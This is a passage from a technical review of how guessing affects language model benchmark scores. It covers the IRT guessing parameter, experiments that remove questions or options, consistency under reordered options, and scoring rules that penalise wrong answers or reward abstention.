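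We can add a small amount r to every test-taker's t, subtract r from every question's d, and replace each c with (cd − r)/(d − r) without changing the top or bottom of the fraction, so every probability stays the same. For a question with b = 0 and c = 0.25, choosing r = 0.25 makes the new c zero. The same answers therefore fit two explanations equally well. Either weak test-takers guess on this question, or nobody guesses on it and nobody is very weak, because t can't be less than 0.25.

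If items differ in discrimination, the data can in principle separate the parameters. In practice, quite different values of a, b and c can give similar curves over the range where most test-takers lie, as Han (2012) notes in *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*. Testers often deal with this by adding prior assumptions about plausible values, as NAEP does, but the fitted c depends heavily on the prior when there are few weak test-takers.

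Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, disagree about how hard the guessing parameter, c, is to estimate. *The 3PL model (3PLM)* describes c as often hard to estimate accurately, with relatively large standard errors. Van der Linden rejects the claim that c is generally hard to estimate, though he mentions special cases in which the data cannot determine it. Both views may be right for different samples, since a national exam has thousands of weak students, while a study of language models may have only a hundred models in total.

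### Why fitted values fall below 1/k

Estimates of c for people are typically slightly below 1/k, according to van der Linden. The usual explanation, which Han credits to Lord, is that distractors attract people with weak knowledge. One of Han's examples asks how many prime numbers are less than 20, with the options 7, 8, 9, 18 and "none of above". The answer is 8. Someone who wrongly counts 1 as a prime gets 9 and chooses that distractor. Someone who has never heard of primes has a one in five chance of guessing correctly, so the person who knows more does worse. Han, Wells and Hambleton, in *Effect of Adjusting Guessing Parameters on Scaling*, describe the performance of weak candidates as a combination of guessing and misinformation, and credit Lord with suggesting the name "pseudo-guessing parameter" for this reason.

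The overlap between the parameters may also contribute to fitted values of c below chance. In the calculation above, the same change lowers c from 0.25 to zero on a question with b = 0 and from 0.25 to 0.20 on a question with b = 1.39. A fitted value below chance may therefore reflect where the fitting method happened to place the ability scale, even if the weakest test-takers guessed blindly.

Han proposes fixing c at 1/k. He illustrates the reasoning with a second version of the prime-number question, with the options 0, 1, 8, 20 and 190. The person who counted nine primes now finds 9 missing, rejects the absurd options and arrives at 8. In the traditional analysis, the new distractors make guessing more successful, so c rises. Han argues that elimination is a form of problem-solving and that the new question is easier, so b should fall instead. Guessing then means only blind guessing,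 which succeeds at the known rate of 1/k. Han reports that fixing c made the other estimates more stable and accurate without worsening the fit.

A curve with its floor at 1/k cannot describe people who score below chance because distractors draw them to wrong answers. Van der Linden objects more strongly to setting c to zero for multiple-choice questions. He argues that even a rough value somewhat above zero is more defensible.

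A fitted floor can also appear when nobody guesses. Raykov and Marcoulides (2020), in *A Note on the Presence of Spurious Pseudo-Guessing Parameters*, warn that a large c can be an artefact of hidden differences in the population. Suppose one in five weak language models saw a question during training and memorised the answer, while the rest always get it wrong. The fitted curve would level off near 0.2 even though none had guessed. A typical sample of language models mixes different training data, sizes and developers, so the warning is quite relevant.

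### Does adding c improve the fit for language models?

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and kept 5,067 questions after removing uninformative ones. They compared item response models with and without the guessing parameter c using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that reward better fit and penalise extra parameters. Adding c improved AIC on only one benchmark, HarmBench, which tests whether language models refuse harmful requests, and did not improve BIC on any.

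On HarmBench, AIC narrowly favoured adding c. The benchmark had 296 questions, so c added 296 parameters. AIC's penalty is 2 per parameter, or 592 in total, and the reported scores imply that the fit improved by about 650. BIC's penalty per parameter is the logarithm of the number of test-takers, for a total of about 1,500, so BIC favoured leaving c out. This is weak evidence against c, because on seven of the eight benchmarks BIC also favoured dropping discrimination, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept after another test strongly supported it.

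These benchmarks are also a poor test of guessing because the language models had no options to guess among. They wrote free-text answers, which automated judges scored. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that the floor on HarmBench may come from lenient judging of some questions, in which case the fitted c reflects the judge more than the language models.

Li and colleagues used far more language models. They fitted the three-parameter model to public leaderboard results and built an adaptive test, which repeatedly picks one of the most informative questions for the current ability estimate and normally stops once its standard error is small enough. They then compared versions with and without c on language models that they had held back from the fitting. One measure was how well the short test could predict accuracy on the full set of questions. At the strictest stopping rule, the average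 errors were:

| Benchmark | Language models used for fitting | Questions | Error with c (questions asked) | Error without c (questions asked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 4,680 | 1,045 | 4.8 points (70) | 2.5 points (198) |
| TruthfulQA | 4,635 | 627 | 2.3 points (48) | 4.9 points (61) |
| HellaSwag | 3,467 | 5,600 | 2.0 points (41) | 3.5 points (81) |
| GSM8K | 3,775 | 1,306 | 3.9 points (70) | 3.6 points (100) |
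| ARC | 3,747 | 839 | 3.2 points (89) | 6.8 points (135) |

Including the guessing parameter c more than halved the error on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and ARC, a test of school science. It made little difference on GSM8K, which makes sense because its arithmetic problems require written answers. Surprisingly, the version without c did better on WinoGrande, where guessing should matter most because each question has only two options. That version also used almost three times as many questions, which may explain its advantage.

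The versions with c stopped earlier on all five benchmarks, but on four their ability estimates were further from the estimates based on all the questions. On WinoGrande, the average difference was 0.155 with c and 0.121 without. The stopping target, a standard error of 0.1, would imply an average difference of about 0.08, so the standard errors of both versions were probably too small. Li and colleagues conclude that including c is a flexible modelling choice rather than a universal requirement.

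Both studies used TruthfulQA. Adding c helped with the multiple-choice answers on the leaderboard but did not improve either criterion for the free-text answers that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected, as one would expect if much of c comes from the answer options. This evidence is only suggestive, because the leaderboard study also had far more language models, which allowed a much better estimate of c.

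Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used smaller samples. They tested 102 language models on 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages, and 103 language models on 400 questions in seven languages from Global MMLU, a translated multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They split the second test into six subject areas, which gave 53 datasets in total, and fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter item response models to each.

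Adding c improved the fit on 43 of the 53 datasets. Extra parameters almost always improve the fit to the data used for fitting, so the ten exceptions are more informative than the improvements. The three-parameter model contains the two-parameter model as a special case, so it should never fit worse. Dhar and colleagues attribute the slightly worse fits to the difficulty of estimating c. On the arithmetic problems, which have no answer options, the average improvement was close to zero.

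They also used each fitted model to choose the most informative half of the questions, then checked whether that half ranked other language models in the same order as the full test. On Global MMLU, selecting with difficulty and discrimination from the three-parameter fit gave a median rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the guessing parameter, c, to the selection formula reduced it to 0.69, about the same as choosing questions at random. On the arithmetic problems, adding c changed almost nothing. The Global MMLU result is a warning about small samples, since each subject area had only about 67 questions and the check used about 20 language models. It doesn't show that c is useless, because the check used raw accuracy as the standard, and raw accuracy includes lucky guesses.

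The choice of fitting method mattered even more. When Dhar and colleagues fitted each model in two standard ways, the average rank correlation between the two sets of difficulty estimates was 0.93 for the one-parameter model and −0.06 for the three-parameter model. They attribute the disagreement to one method, which produced negative discriminations, and rely on the other for their main results. A researcher who ran only the method they blame could have reported difficulties almost unrelated to those from the other.

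### Fixing c or borrowing it from people

Fixing c at 1/k avoids these estimation problems. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this for 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks with 5,511 questions. The tasks have between 2 and 19 options, so c ranges from 1/2 to 1/19. Kearns applied the curve to average scores on whole tasks instead of single questions, which requires the simplifying assumption that all questions in a task are equally difficult. For an average score B, the central part of the calculation is

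$$\log\frac{B-c}{1-B}.$$

This is the log-odds of chance-adjusted accuracy. If B is at or below c, the logarithm is undefined, so the method needs a separate rule for tasks where a weak language model scores no better than chance. On a two-option task, about half of all blind guessers would score at or below chance.

The same simplification shows how c affects the GPQA comparison. The table treats all GPQA Diamond questions as equally difficult with a = 1, and places each test-taker relative to that difficulty:

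| Test-taker | Accuracy | Ability minus difficulty, c = 0.25 | Ability minus difficulty, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 2.96 | 3.26 |
| Specialists | 65% | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 | 39% | −1.47 | −0.45 |
| Skilled non-experts with web access | 34% | −1.99 | −0.66 |

Allowing for guessing increases GPT-6 Astra's lead over the specialists from 2.64 to 2.83 units, or 7%. Adjusting accuracy for chance widened the same lead by a third, but on the ability scale guessing mostly affects low scores. For example, GPT-4's distance below the specialists grows by half, from 1.07 to 1.61 units. For GPT-6 Astra, sampling error on 198 questions is about 0.4 units, which is more than the change from including c. The choice of c therefore matters little for whether the leading language models beat the 65% norm, although doubts about the norm itself remain.

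Another option would be to use parameters that testers have already estimated for people. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, 2025) tried this with 18 language models and 549 four-option NAEP questions in reading, US history and economics. They used the published values of a, b and c to calculate an average student's probability of answering each question correctly. They then compared this with the probability each language model assigned to the right answer, after adjusting the language models' confidence to resemble students' answers.

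The correlations were mostly weak. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds they were negative, so the language models were more confident on questions that students found harder. Actual student results correlated almost perfectly with the predictions. Because the experiment tested all three parameters together, it cannot show how much of the mismatch came from c. It does show that reusing the human parameters is not enough to put language models and people on one ability scale.

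Parameters transfer better from older language models to newer ones. Li and colleagues estimated parameters for ARC from 2,998 language models released before May 2024 and tested them on 322 later ones. The average error in predicted accuracy was 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when they split the language models at random.

### What c means for a language model

Kearns interprets c as luck, reasoning that the worst language models should score 1/k by random guessing. Dhar and colleagues define it more broadly as success by chance or without relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues warn against treating it as literal random guessing and suggest that it may also reflect answer priors, memorisation, learned heuristics, prompt format or how the model generates its answer.

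An answer prior is a tendency to choose a particular letter regardless of the question. Suppose half of the weak language models always choose A and the other half guess evenly among four options. On questions whose answer is A, the floor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. On all other questions it is 0.125. If the four letters are correct equally often, the average floor is still 0.25, so fixing c at 1/k would match the average but be wrong for every question. Shuffling the options removes this problem, which is why Säuberli and colleagues averaged over four orders.

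Memorisation raises the floor, and shuffling the options would not necessarily fix this. If 20% of weak language models have memorised an answer and the rest guess, the floor on a four-option question is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40. Learned heuristics, such as choosing the most carefully worded option, can have a similar effect. Choices-only accuracy measures the effect of these heuristics more directly, because the language model sees the options but not the question.

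The arithmetic problems in the study by Dhar and colleagues give some evidence against reading c as a measure of guessing. These problems have no answer options, so lucky choices among options cannot explain c. Yet the fitted values of c for the same problem in different languages had an average rank correlation of 0.35, close to the 0.36 for multiple-choice questions. Dhar and colleagues conclude that some questions have a floor on the chance of a correct answer whatever the language. The fitted c may instead have absorbed part of the difficulty, which was more consistent across languages than c was. In either case, a repeatable value of c is not enough to show that it measures guessing.

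The cause matters when someone uses c to correct a score. The three-parameter model gives each question the same floor for all test-takers, but memorisation and heuristics differ between language models. Two language models with the same pattern of right and wrong answers get the same ability estimate, even if one remembered the answers and the other worked them out. Partial knowledge is a similar problem, because better-informed test-takers guess better. Han describes a model by San Martín, del Pino and De Boeck (2006) that lets success at guessing rise with ability. This would help with partial knowledge, but not with memorisation, which depends on what was in the training data. To detect memorisation, a tester would need new or reworded questions on the same material.

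## Experiments that remove the question or the answer options

An item response model can show that weak language models often get a question right, but not why. Experimenters can investigate the reason by removing the question or the answer options. If a language model still answers correctly without the question, it must be using the options or its memory. If it fails only when the options are removed, it may have relied on recognising the answer or eliminating distractors.

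### Answering without the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right answer without seeing the question, to measure how much the options give away (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025). They trained it on the benchmark's training set if there was one, and otherwise on half of the test. They then measured its accuracy on the remaining questions, still showing it only the options.

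| Benchmark | Chance baseline | Choices-only accuracy | Chance-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images, with the images hidden too) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |

The trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though random guessing scores lower on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's extra distractors, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options contain more cues. Choices-only accuracy was higher still, at 61%, on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model.

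Attempts to remove the cues can also fail. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and earlier researchers found that language models could score up to 70% without seeing the question. They selected a subset, GoldenSwag, on which models scored lower without the question. The trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag, so the selection apparently removed cues that untrained models use but left others that a model can learn to use through training.

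TruthfulQA has a similar history. In an older version, several distractors were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version with one right and one wrong answer, similar in length and format where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, which TruthfulQA's creators took as a sign that models had not relied much on the old cue. This is weak evidence, because random guessing scores 50% on the new version and 20% or less on the old one. A model that knew 70% of the answers and guessed at the rest would score about 75% on the old version and 85% on the new one. Cues could therefore have added several points to its old score, and its new score would still be higher. The trained model's 83% shows that the two-option version has cues too, whether or not other models use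 them.

Using choices-only accuracy instead of the chance baseline can change a corrected score substantially. If a model scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, its corrected score is (80 − 10)/90 = 78% with the chance baseline of 10%, but (80 − 41)/59 = 66% with a choices-only accuracy of 41%.

The second figure is a stress test, not an estimate of what the model knows. Qwen3-4B learned the cues from examples with the answers marked. Without that training, when only prompted, it scored just 23% on MMLU-Pro, and using that as the floor gives a corrected score of 74%. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model that can see the question might not use the cues at all. However, 41% is only a lower limit on how much can be inferred from the options, since a better classifier might find more cues.

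A floor of 41% also assumes that cues work equally often on questions whose answers the model knows and those it doesn't. Cues add little to its score if they mostly point to answers it already knows, but could account for up to 41 of its 80 points if they work mainly on the other questions.

When Eltahir and colleagues removed only the passages from RACE, a reading test, models kept 57% of their accuracy on average. Guessing and general knowledge explain some of that, but a good RACE score clearly doesn't come entirely from reading the passage.

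### Working out the missing question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, dispute the common view that success without the question is always a flaw. They gave 12 language models 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. Without special training for the task, all the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC.

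When models saw only the answer options, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It helped more often when they could also see the question. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer made only a slight difference.

Balepur and colleagues then read 180 reasoning traces from three models on ARC to see how the models chose an answer. Some traces used shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, rejected options that were false in themselves, noticed what several options had in common or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed the question and got the answer right, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it got the answer wrong. Shallow cues were more common when the model answered incorrectly.

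A model that works out the question from the answer options and then answers it has used knowledge of the subject. The same knowledge would have earned the mark with the question visible, so subtracting that success as luck would be wrong. This is another reason why choices-only accuracy is too high to serve as the floor in a correction for guessing.

Reasoning traces are limited evidence because they may leave out what determined the answer. These traces did pass three standard checks, and in one of them they usually mentioned cues that the experimenters had planted in the options. A model might also have memorized the test and recalled the question from its options. None of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, but Balepur and colleagues could not rule out memorization.

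Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored only slightly higher on SuperGPQA when they saw the question than when they didn't, so those scores are little evidence that the models can answer graduate-level questions. The gap was noticeably wider when they reasoned first.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 12 benchmarks, tries to separate two ways a model can find the right answer without seeing the question. In one example, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The audit counts a question as having a shortcut only if models find the answer without seeing the question and their guess at the question is wrong. By this definition, 21% of the questions in one benchmark had shortcuts.

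The same audit checked whether questions were available online and whether they broke any of 19 rules that educators use when writing tests. It found 47% of TruthfulQA online, and every HellaSwag question broke at least two rules. Models tended to do better on questions that were online and worse on badly written ones. Removing the badly written questions changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random would. These counts are approximate because a language model judged the questions. Its judgments about shortcuts, for example, matched those of human annotators 82% of the time.

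*BenchMarker* also reports that the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro lowered scores as intended, but that some were implausible and others left questions with more than one right answer. These faults distort the corrected score in opposite directions. A test-taker who can rule out four of ten options as absurd will guess right one time in six, so a floor of 10% is too low. If two options are right and the key accepts only one, a model that knows the subject can still lose the mark, and the correction then lowers its score a little further.

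### Answering without the options

A model's free-response accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly from the question alone. Free-response answers are difficult to grade, so Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a second language model decides whether the answer is equivalent to a reference answer.

The first test used hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the program and 0 is no better than chance, a matching model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek V3 scored only 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference, and multiple-choice results scored 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and the program, the model being tested was right with the options and wrong without them.

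They also showed the model each option separately and gave credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the distractors. The score of about 50% was close to the 52% from answer matching, but this method often gave credit for the wrong questions, and its agreement with the program was only 0.43.

Some GPQA Diamond questions don't have a definite answer without their options, so Chandak and colleagues kept only the 126 of 198 that two annotators considered specific enough and thought had a single right answer. Without the options, accuracy on these questions fell by over 20%, and the best models scored 60%. Even if that fall was relative rather than in percentage points, a model at 60% with a typical fall would have scored at least 75% with the options. Correcting 75% for guessing gives 67%, so the corrected score would still have been at least seven points too high.

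The ranking of the 17 models changed too. Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4.1 Nano rose, while WizardLM 2 and a few other open-weight models dropped.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, made a similar comparison with newer models, giving 18 of them GPQA Diamond questions without options. Eleven of the 18 had also answered the questions with options, and the table compares their results with what the correction for guessing predicts. The table also includes an experiment from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which used questions about the news.

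| Questions and models | With options | Predicted by the formula | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, mean of 11 models | 66% | 55% | 51% |
| GPQA Diamond, best model | 91% | 88% | 77% |
| News, six chatbots with web search | 87% | 84% | 70–71% |

On GPQA Diamond, the formula's correction is within four points of the actual fall in the average model's score when the options are removed. For the best model, the formula subtracts three points, but the score fell by 14. This second result is less certain because the comparison used only the questions that Chen could grade for every model, apparently 79, which gives the best score a standard error of about five points. The model that did best without options may also not be the one that did best with them.

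The formula predicts a much larger fall for the average model than for the best one, but the actual falls were nearly equal, at 15 and 14 points. Questions that need their options could explain this, because a strong model loses more marks on them than a weak one when the options are removed. If no model can earn a mark on a tenth of the questions without the options, and know-or-guess holds for the rest, the predicted scores become 49% for the average model and 79% for the best, both within about two points of the results.

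That explanation is plausible for Chen's questions. Chandak and colleagues set aside 72 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and Chen mentions no such screening. But it can't be the whole explanation, because when Chandak and colleagues tested models on the questions they kept, the models still lost more than the formula predicts.

Options can also help a strong model catch mistakes. According to Chandak and colleagues, models usually try to solve a multiple-choice question as if there were no options. If their result matches no option, they try again or consider each option in turn. The mismatch alerts the model to a calculation error, which the question alone would not do. The correction for guessing does not remove the marks gained this way, which come from neither luck nor knowledge of the answer.

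Chen also found that, without options, all 18 models failed on 10 of the 79 questions. With options, each of 130 questions got a right answer from at least one model in a larger group of 52. Guessing alone could produce much of this difference. If 18 models guessed blindly and independently on a four-option question, the chance that all of them missed it would be only 0.6%. A right answer from one model in a large group is therefore almost no evidence that any of them knew the answer.

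### Token limits and automated graders

A free-response score can understate what a model knows. Some of Chen's models used up their limit of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. Chen repeated those questions with limits of 8,192 and then 16,384 tokens. Even so, only 79 of the 130 questions had a usable answer from all 18 models. The other 51 were harder, so free-response accuracy on the full set would probably be lower.

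Token limits can distort multiple-choice scores just as badly. In the first GPQA Diamond run for *The Metanym Game*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 82 of 198 questions right under a limit of 2,048 tokens, because 103 of its replies contained no readable answer. When the experimenters retried 90 of the questions, it got 78 right. Comparing a cut-off run in one format with a complete run in the other could make the format appear to have a large effect when it had none.

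The number of questions that every model failed also depends on the grading rule. Chen used five language models as judges, gave credit by majority vote and did not let a judge grade its own model's answers. The number would have been 19 if Chen had required all five judges to agree, and three if one favourable judge had been enough. Chen notes that no human had checked the verdicts.

Chandak and colleagues compared automated grading with human grading on GPQA Diamond, and recent matching models agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other. But the humans also compared answers with a reference, so the comparison does not test whether the reference was right. Chandak and colleagues also did not test models that try to fool the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once.

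In the news experiment, Suzgun and colleagues asked about concrete details such as names, dates and figures, and three language models graded the free responses. The graders agreed unanimously on 94.7% of the 850 answers, and the overall score varied by less than a point between them. Grading therefore does not explain the fall of about 16 points, which is much larger than the three points that the formula predicts.

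The strongest chatbots in that experiment lost 11 to 13 points and the weakest lost 22, but their ranking didn't change. The options probably helped by showing which version of a story the question was about. Chatbots often found a different article on the same subject and gave its figures. If a chatbot has five options and its figure isn't among them, it can search again. The drops may therefore be more relevant to news search than to science questions.

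### Evidence from newer models

Neither Chandak and colleagues nor Chen tested GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. Both models score about 96% on GPQA Diamond with options, or about 95% after correcting for guessing. If a tenth of the questions can't be answered without their options, the know-or-guess assumption would predict a free-response score of about 86%. The score would be lower still if the models also use the options to check their answers. These free-response estimates are guesses based on older models, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes that the options would help them catch.

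The closest measurement for a recent model comes from Eltahir and colleagues, who pooled the options of five GPQA questions into a list of 20. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.7% on the ordinary version and 81.2% on the pooled one. Under know-or-guess, it should have scored 85.7% on the pooled version, because a lucky guess is less likely among 20 options than among four. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b also fell short, scoring 50.8% when know-or-guess predicts 56.3%. As in the reading test, both models had little or no time to reason.

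Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, scored 31.6% on the ordinary version, so its predicted score on the pooled version was about 13%, but it scored 23.4%. It may have recognized which four options belonged to each question. A guesser who can do that will still be right a quarter of the time, however long the list is. For a weak model, the pooled score is therefore too high to substitute for free-response accuracy.

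### Changing the number of options

Another way to test know-or-guess is to ask the same kind of question with different numbers of options. A model that knows a proportion $a$ of the answers should have an accuracy with $k$ options of

$$a + \frac{1-a}{k}.$$

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ArchitectureIQ* with questions about training neural networks. Each question describes a dataset and several training recipes and asks which recipe will give the best result. To find the answers, they ran every recipe with ten random seeds. They built questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 recipes, and the curve fitted the accuracy of all four tested models with $R^2$ of at least 0.94. The leading models scored about 76% with three options, which corresponds to $a$ = 64%.

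Know-or-guess may work here because a program drew all the options, right and wrong, from the same pool of real recipes, so the right one is less likely to stand out by its wording. But the test of the curve was not very demanding. One of the five points for each model was the case with only one option, where accuracy is 100% by definition. Other curves that fall steeply and then level off might fit the other four points just as well.

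In *Turkish MMLU Pro*, Bayram (2026) added options to existing exam questions and got a very different result. Each question had five options, and a language model chose five more from other questions on the same subject. On 981 questions, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. The know-or-guess model predicts a fall of less than one point. Correcting for guessing gives 92.1% and 81.2%, so the correction did not make scores on the two versions comparable.

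Faulty questions probably caused much of the fall. An option that is wrong for one question can be right for another, especially if the other question asks which statement is *not* true. GPT-6 Astra lost 24.4 points on questions that a simple filter flagged as negative and 5.9 points on the others. It got 115 questions right with five options and wrong with ten, and it chose one of the added options on 102 of them. In a check of 200 questions, one set of reviews found that 47 had more than one right answer, and a second set found that 31 did.

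Bayram therefore does not recommend ranking models by their ten-option scores. A corrected score is meaningful only if someone has checked that the added options are wrong.

### Repeating questions with reordered options

A tester can also keep all the options and ask the question several times, with the options in a different order each time. A model that guesses afresh among $k$ options each time has a $1/k^r$ chance of being right in all $r$ attempts. One such method, CircularEval, uses every rotation of the options and gives credit only if the model is right each time. For a four-option question, this lowers the chance baseline from 1/4 to 1/256.

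What repetition reveals depends on how the model chooses:

| How the model answers a four-option question | Chance of being right once | Chance of being right in all four rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% | 0.4% |
| Narrows to two options, then guesses afresh | 50% | 6% |
| Always chooses A | 25% | 0% |
| Takes a liking to one option at random and sticks to it | 25% | 25% |
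| Follows a cue in the wording of the right option | 100% | 100% |

Repetition removes luck that varies from one attempt to the next. Someone who knows 53.3% of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest should score 65% on a single attempt, but 53.5% if a question counts only when it is answered correctly four times in a row. Unlike the formula, this method also removes most of the credit for partial knowledge, and it shows which questions the model gets right reliably. It doesn't separate knowledge from a stable preference that happens to be right, or from a cue that remains when the options are reordered. Repeating the same prompt is even less informative, because a model with its randomness turned off will usually repeat its answer even when that answer was a lucky guess.

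Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, also altered the options. They made 26 versions of each five-option question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In some they shuffled the options or replaced a distractor with "none of the above". In others they paired the right answer with a single distractor, with or without "none of the above" as a third option. Someone guessing blindly would get all 26 right about once in 16 trillion attempts.

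They then counted the questions on which a model was right in at least a given share of the versions:

| Requirement | GPT-4o | MedLlama3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original question | 85% | 74% |
| Right in at least half of the versions | 91% | 75% |
| Right in at least 80% | 84% | 49% |
| Right in at least 90% | 79% | 34% |
| Right in all versions | 73% | 18% |

GPT-4o led MedLlama3, a small model trained on medical text, by 11 points on the original questions and by 55 points when full consistency was required. Scores can rise under the mildest requirement because many versions have only two or three options. A blind guesser would average 33% over the 26 versions, compared with 20% on the original questions, so the average over all versions is not comparable with the original score.

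Requiring a model to get all 26 versions of a question right can underestimate its knowledge. If a model knows an answer but slips in 1% of versions, it has only a 77% chance of getting all 26 right. A slip rate of 0.6% would be enough to take GPT-4o from 85% to 73%. MedLlama3's drop would require a rate of about 5%. A model that knew 74% of the answers and slipped that often would still be right in at least 80% of the versions on nearly all of the questions it knew. MedLlama3 reached that level on only 49% of the questions, so occasional slips don't explain its result, and much of its original score came from answers that changed with the options. Reporting several levels of consistency is therefore useful. *CAT* (2025) does this by plotting accuracy against the level required and comparing the curve with that of a simulated guesser.

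Cavalin and colleagues combine the results into a single score, consistency-rebalanced accuracy. If $A$ is accuracy on the original questions and $B$ is the share of questions with every version right, the score is

$$A \times \bigl(1 - (A - B)\bigr).$$

GPT-4o scores 74% and MedLlama3 32%. The score penalises inconsistency, but it does not estimate how many questions a model can answer without guessing. A blind guesser on five-option questions has $A$ = 0.2 and $B$ close to zero, so it scores 16%, when a correction for guessing should give about zero. The formula can also give a more accurate model a lower score. When $B$ is zero, a model with 50% accuracy scores 25%, while one with 90% accuracy scores 9%. $B$ on its own is easier to interpret, as long as readers remember that it counts every slip as missing knowledge.

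Cavalin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and small models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their results show how much consistency can differ between models with similar scores, but not how consistent today's leading models are.

*VeRA* (2026) made 871 variants of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants. If the models had depended heavily on remembering the exact questions, they should have done worse on the variants. But *VeRA* does not treat the comparison as a proper test of familiarity, because language models had to validate the new answers. The variants also kept the multiple-choice format, so any help from the options would have raised both scores.

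## Experiments that penalise wrong answers or reward abstention

Hiding the question or the options helps show where a right answer came from. Other experiments keep the questions unchanged but change the scoring rule, so that a model gains by abstaining when it would probably be wrong.

### When answering pays

Under number-right scoring, a guess can only help, so abstaining never pays. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $L$ marks, abstaining earns nothing and a model has probability $p$ of being right. Answering then earns

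$$p - (1-p)L$$

on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With the formula score's penalty of $1/(k-1)$, the confidence threshold for answering is $1/k$, the success rate of a blind guess. Larger penalties raise the threshold, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 mark, 75% for 3 marks, 90% for 9 and 99% for 100. A tester can set any threshold $t$ by using a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, the rule in *Answer or Abstain* (2026).

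A tester can also give zero marks for a wrong answer and $t$ marks for abstaining. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ turns this rule into the penalty rule, so the best strategy is the same. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prefer rewarding abstention because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

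### Six scoring schemes from education

*Check The Scoreboard* compared number-right scoring with six schemes from educational testing. It gave 31 models 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with the scoring rule in the prompt. The last column shows how closely each scheme's ranking of the models on ARC matched their ranking by accuracy, where 1 means the same order.

| Scheme | What the model does | Marks for a question with $k$ options | Rank correlation with accuracy |
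|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based marking | Picks an answer and a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 if right; 0, −2 or −6 if wrong | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | Picks an answer or abstains | 1 if right; −1/(k − 1) if wrong; 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
| Probability allocation | Divides a total weight of 1 among the options | More for putting weight on the right answer (Brier score) | 0.86 |
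| Answer until correct | Tries again after each wrong answer | (r − 1)/(k − 1), with r options left when it finds the answer | 0.86 |
| Elimination | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | Share of distractors listed; 0 if it lists the right answer | 0.80 |
| Elimination with a penalty | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | 1/(k − 1) per distractor listed; −1 for listing the right answer | 0.80 |

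Rephrasing the number-right prompt produced an ARC ranking that had a correlation of 0.93 with the original. Negative marking and confidence-based marking changed the ranking no more than this rephrasing did, but the other four schemes changed it more. Many of the changes in rank could be noise, because 23 of the 31 models scored between 95% and 98.1% on ARC, where the standard error is about half a point, and each scheme was run only once.

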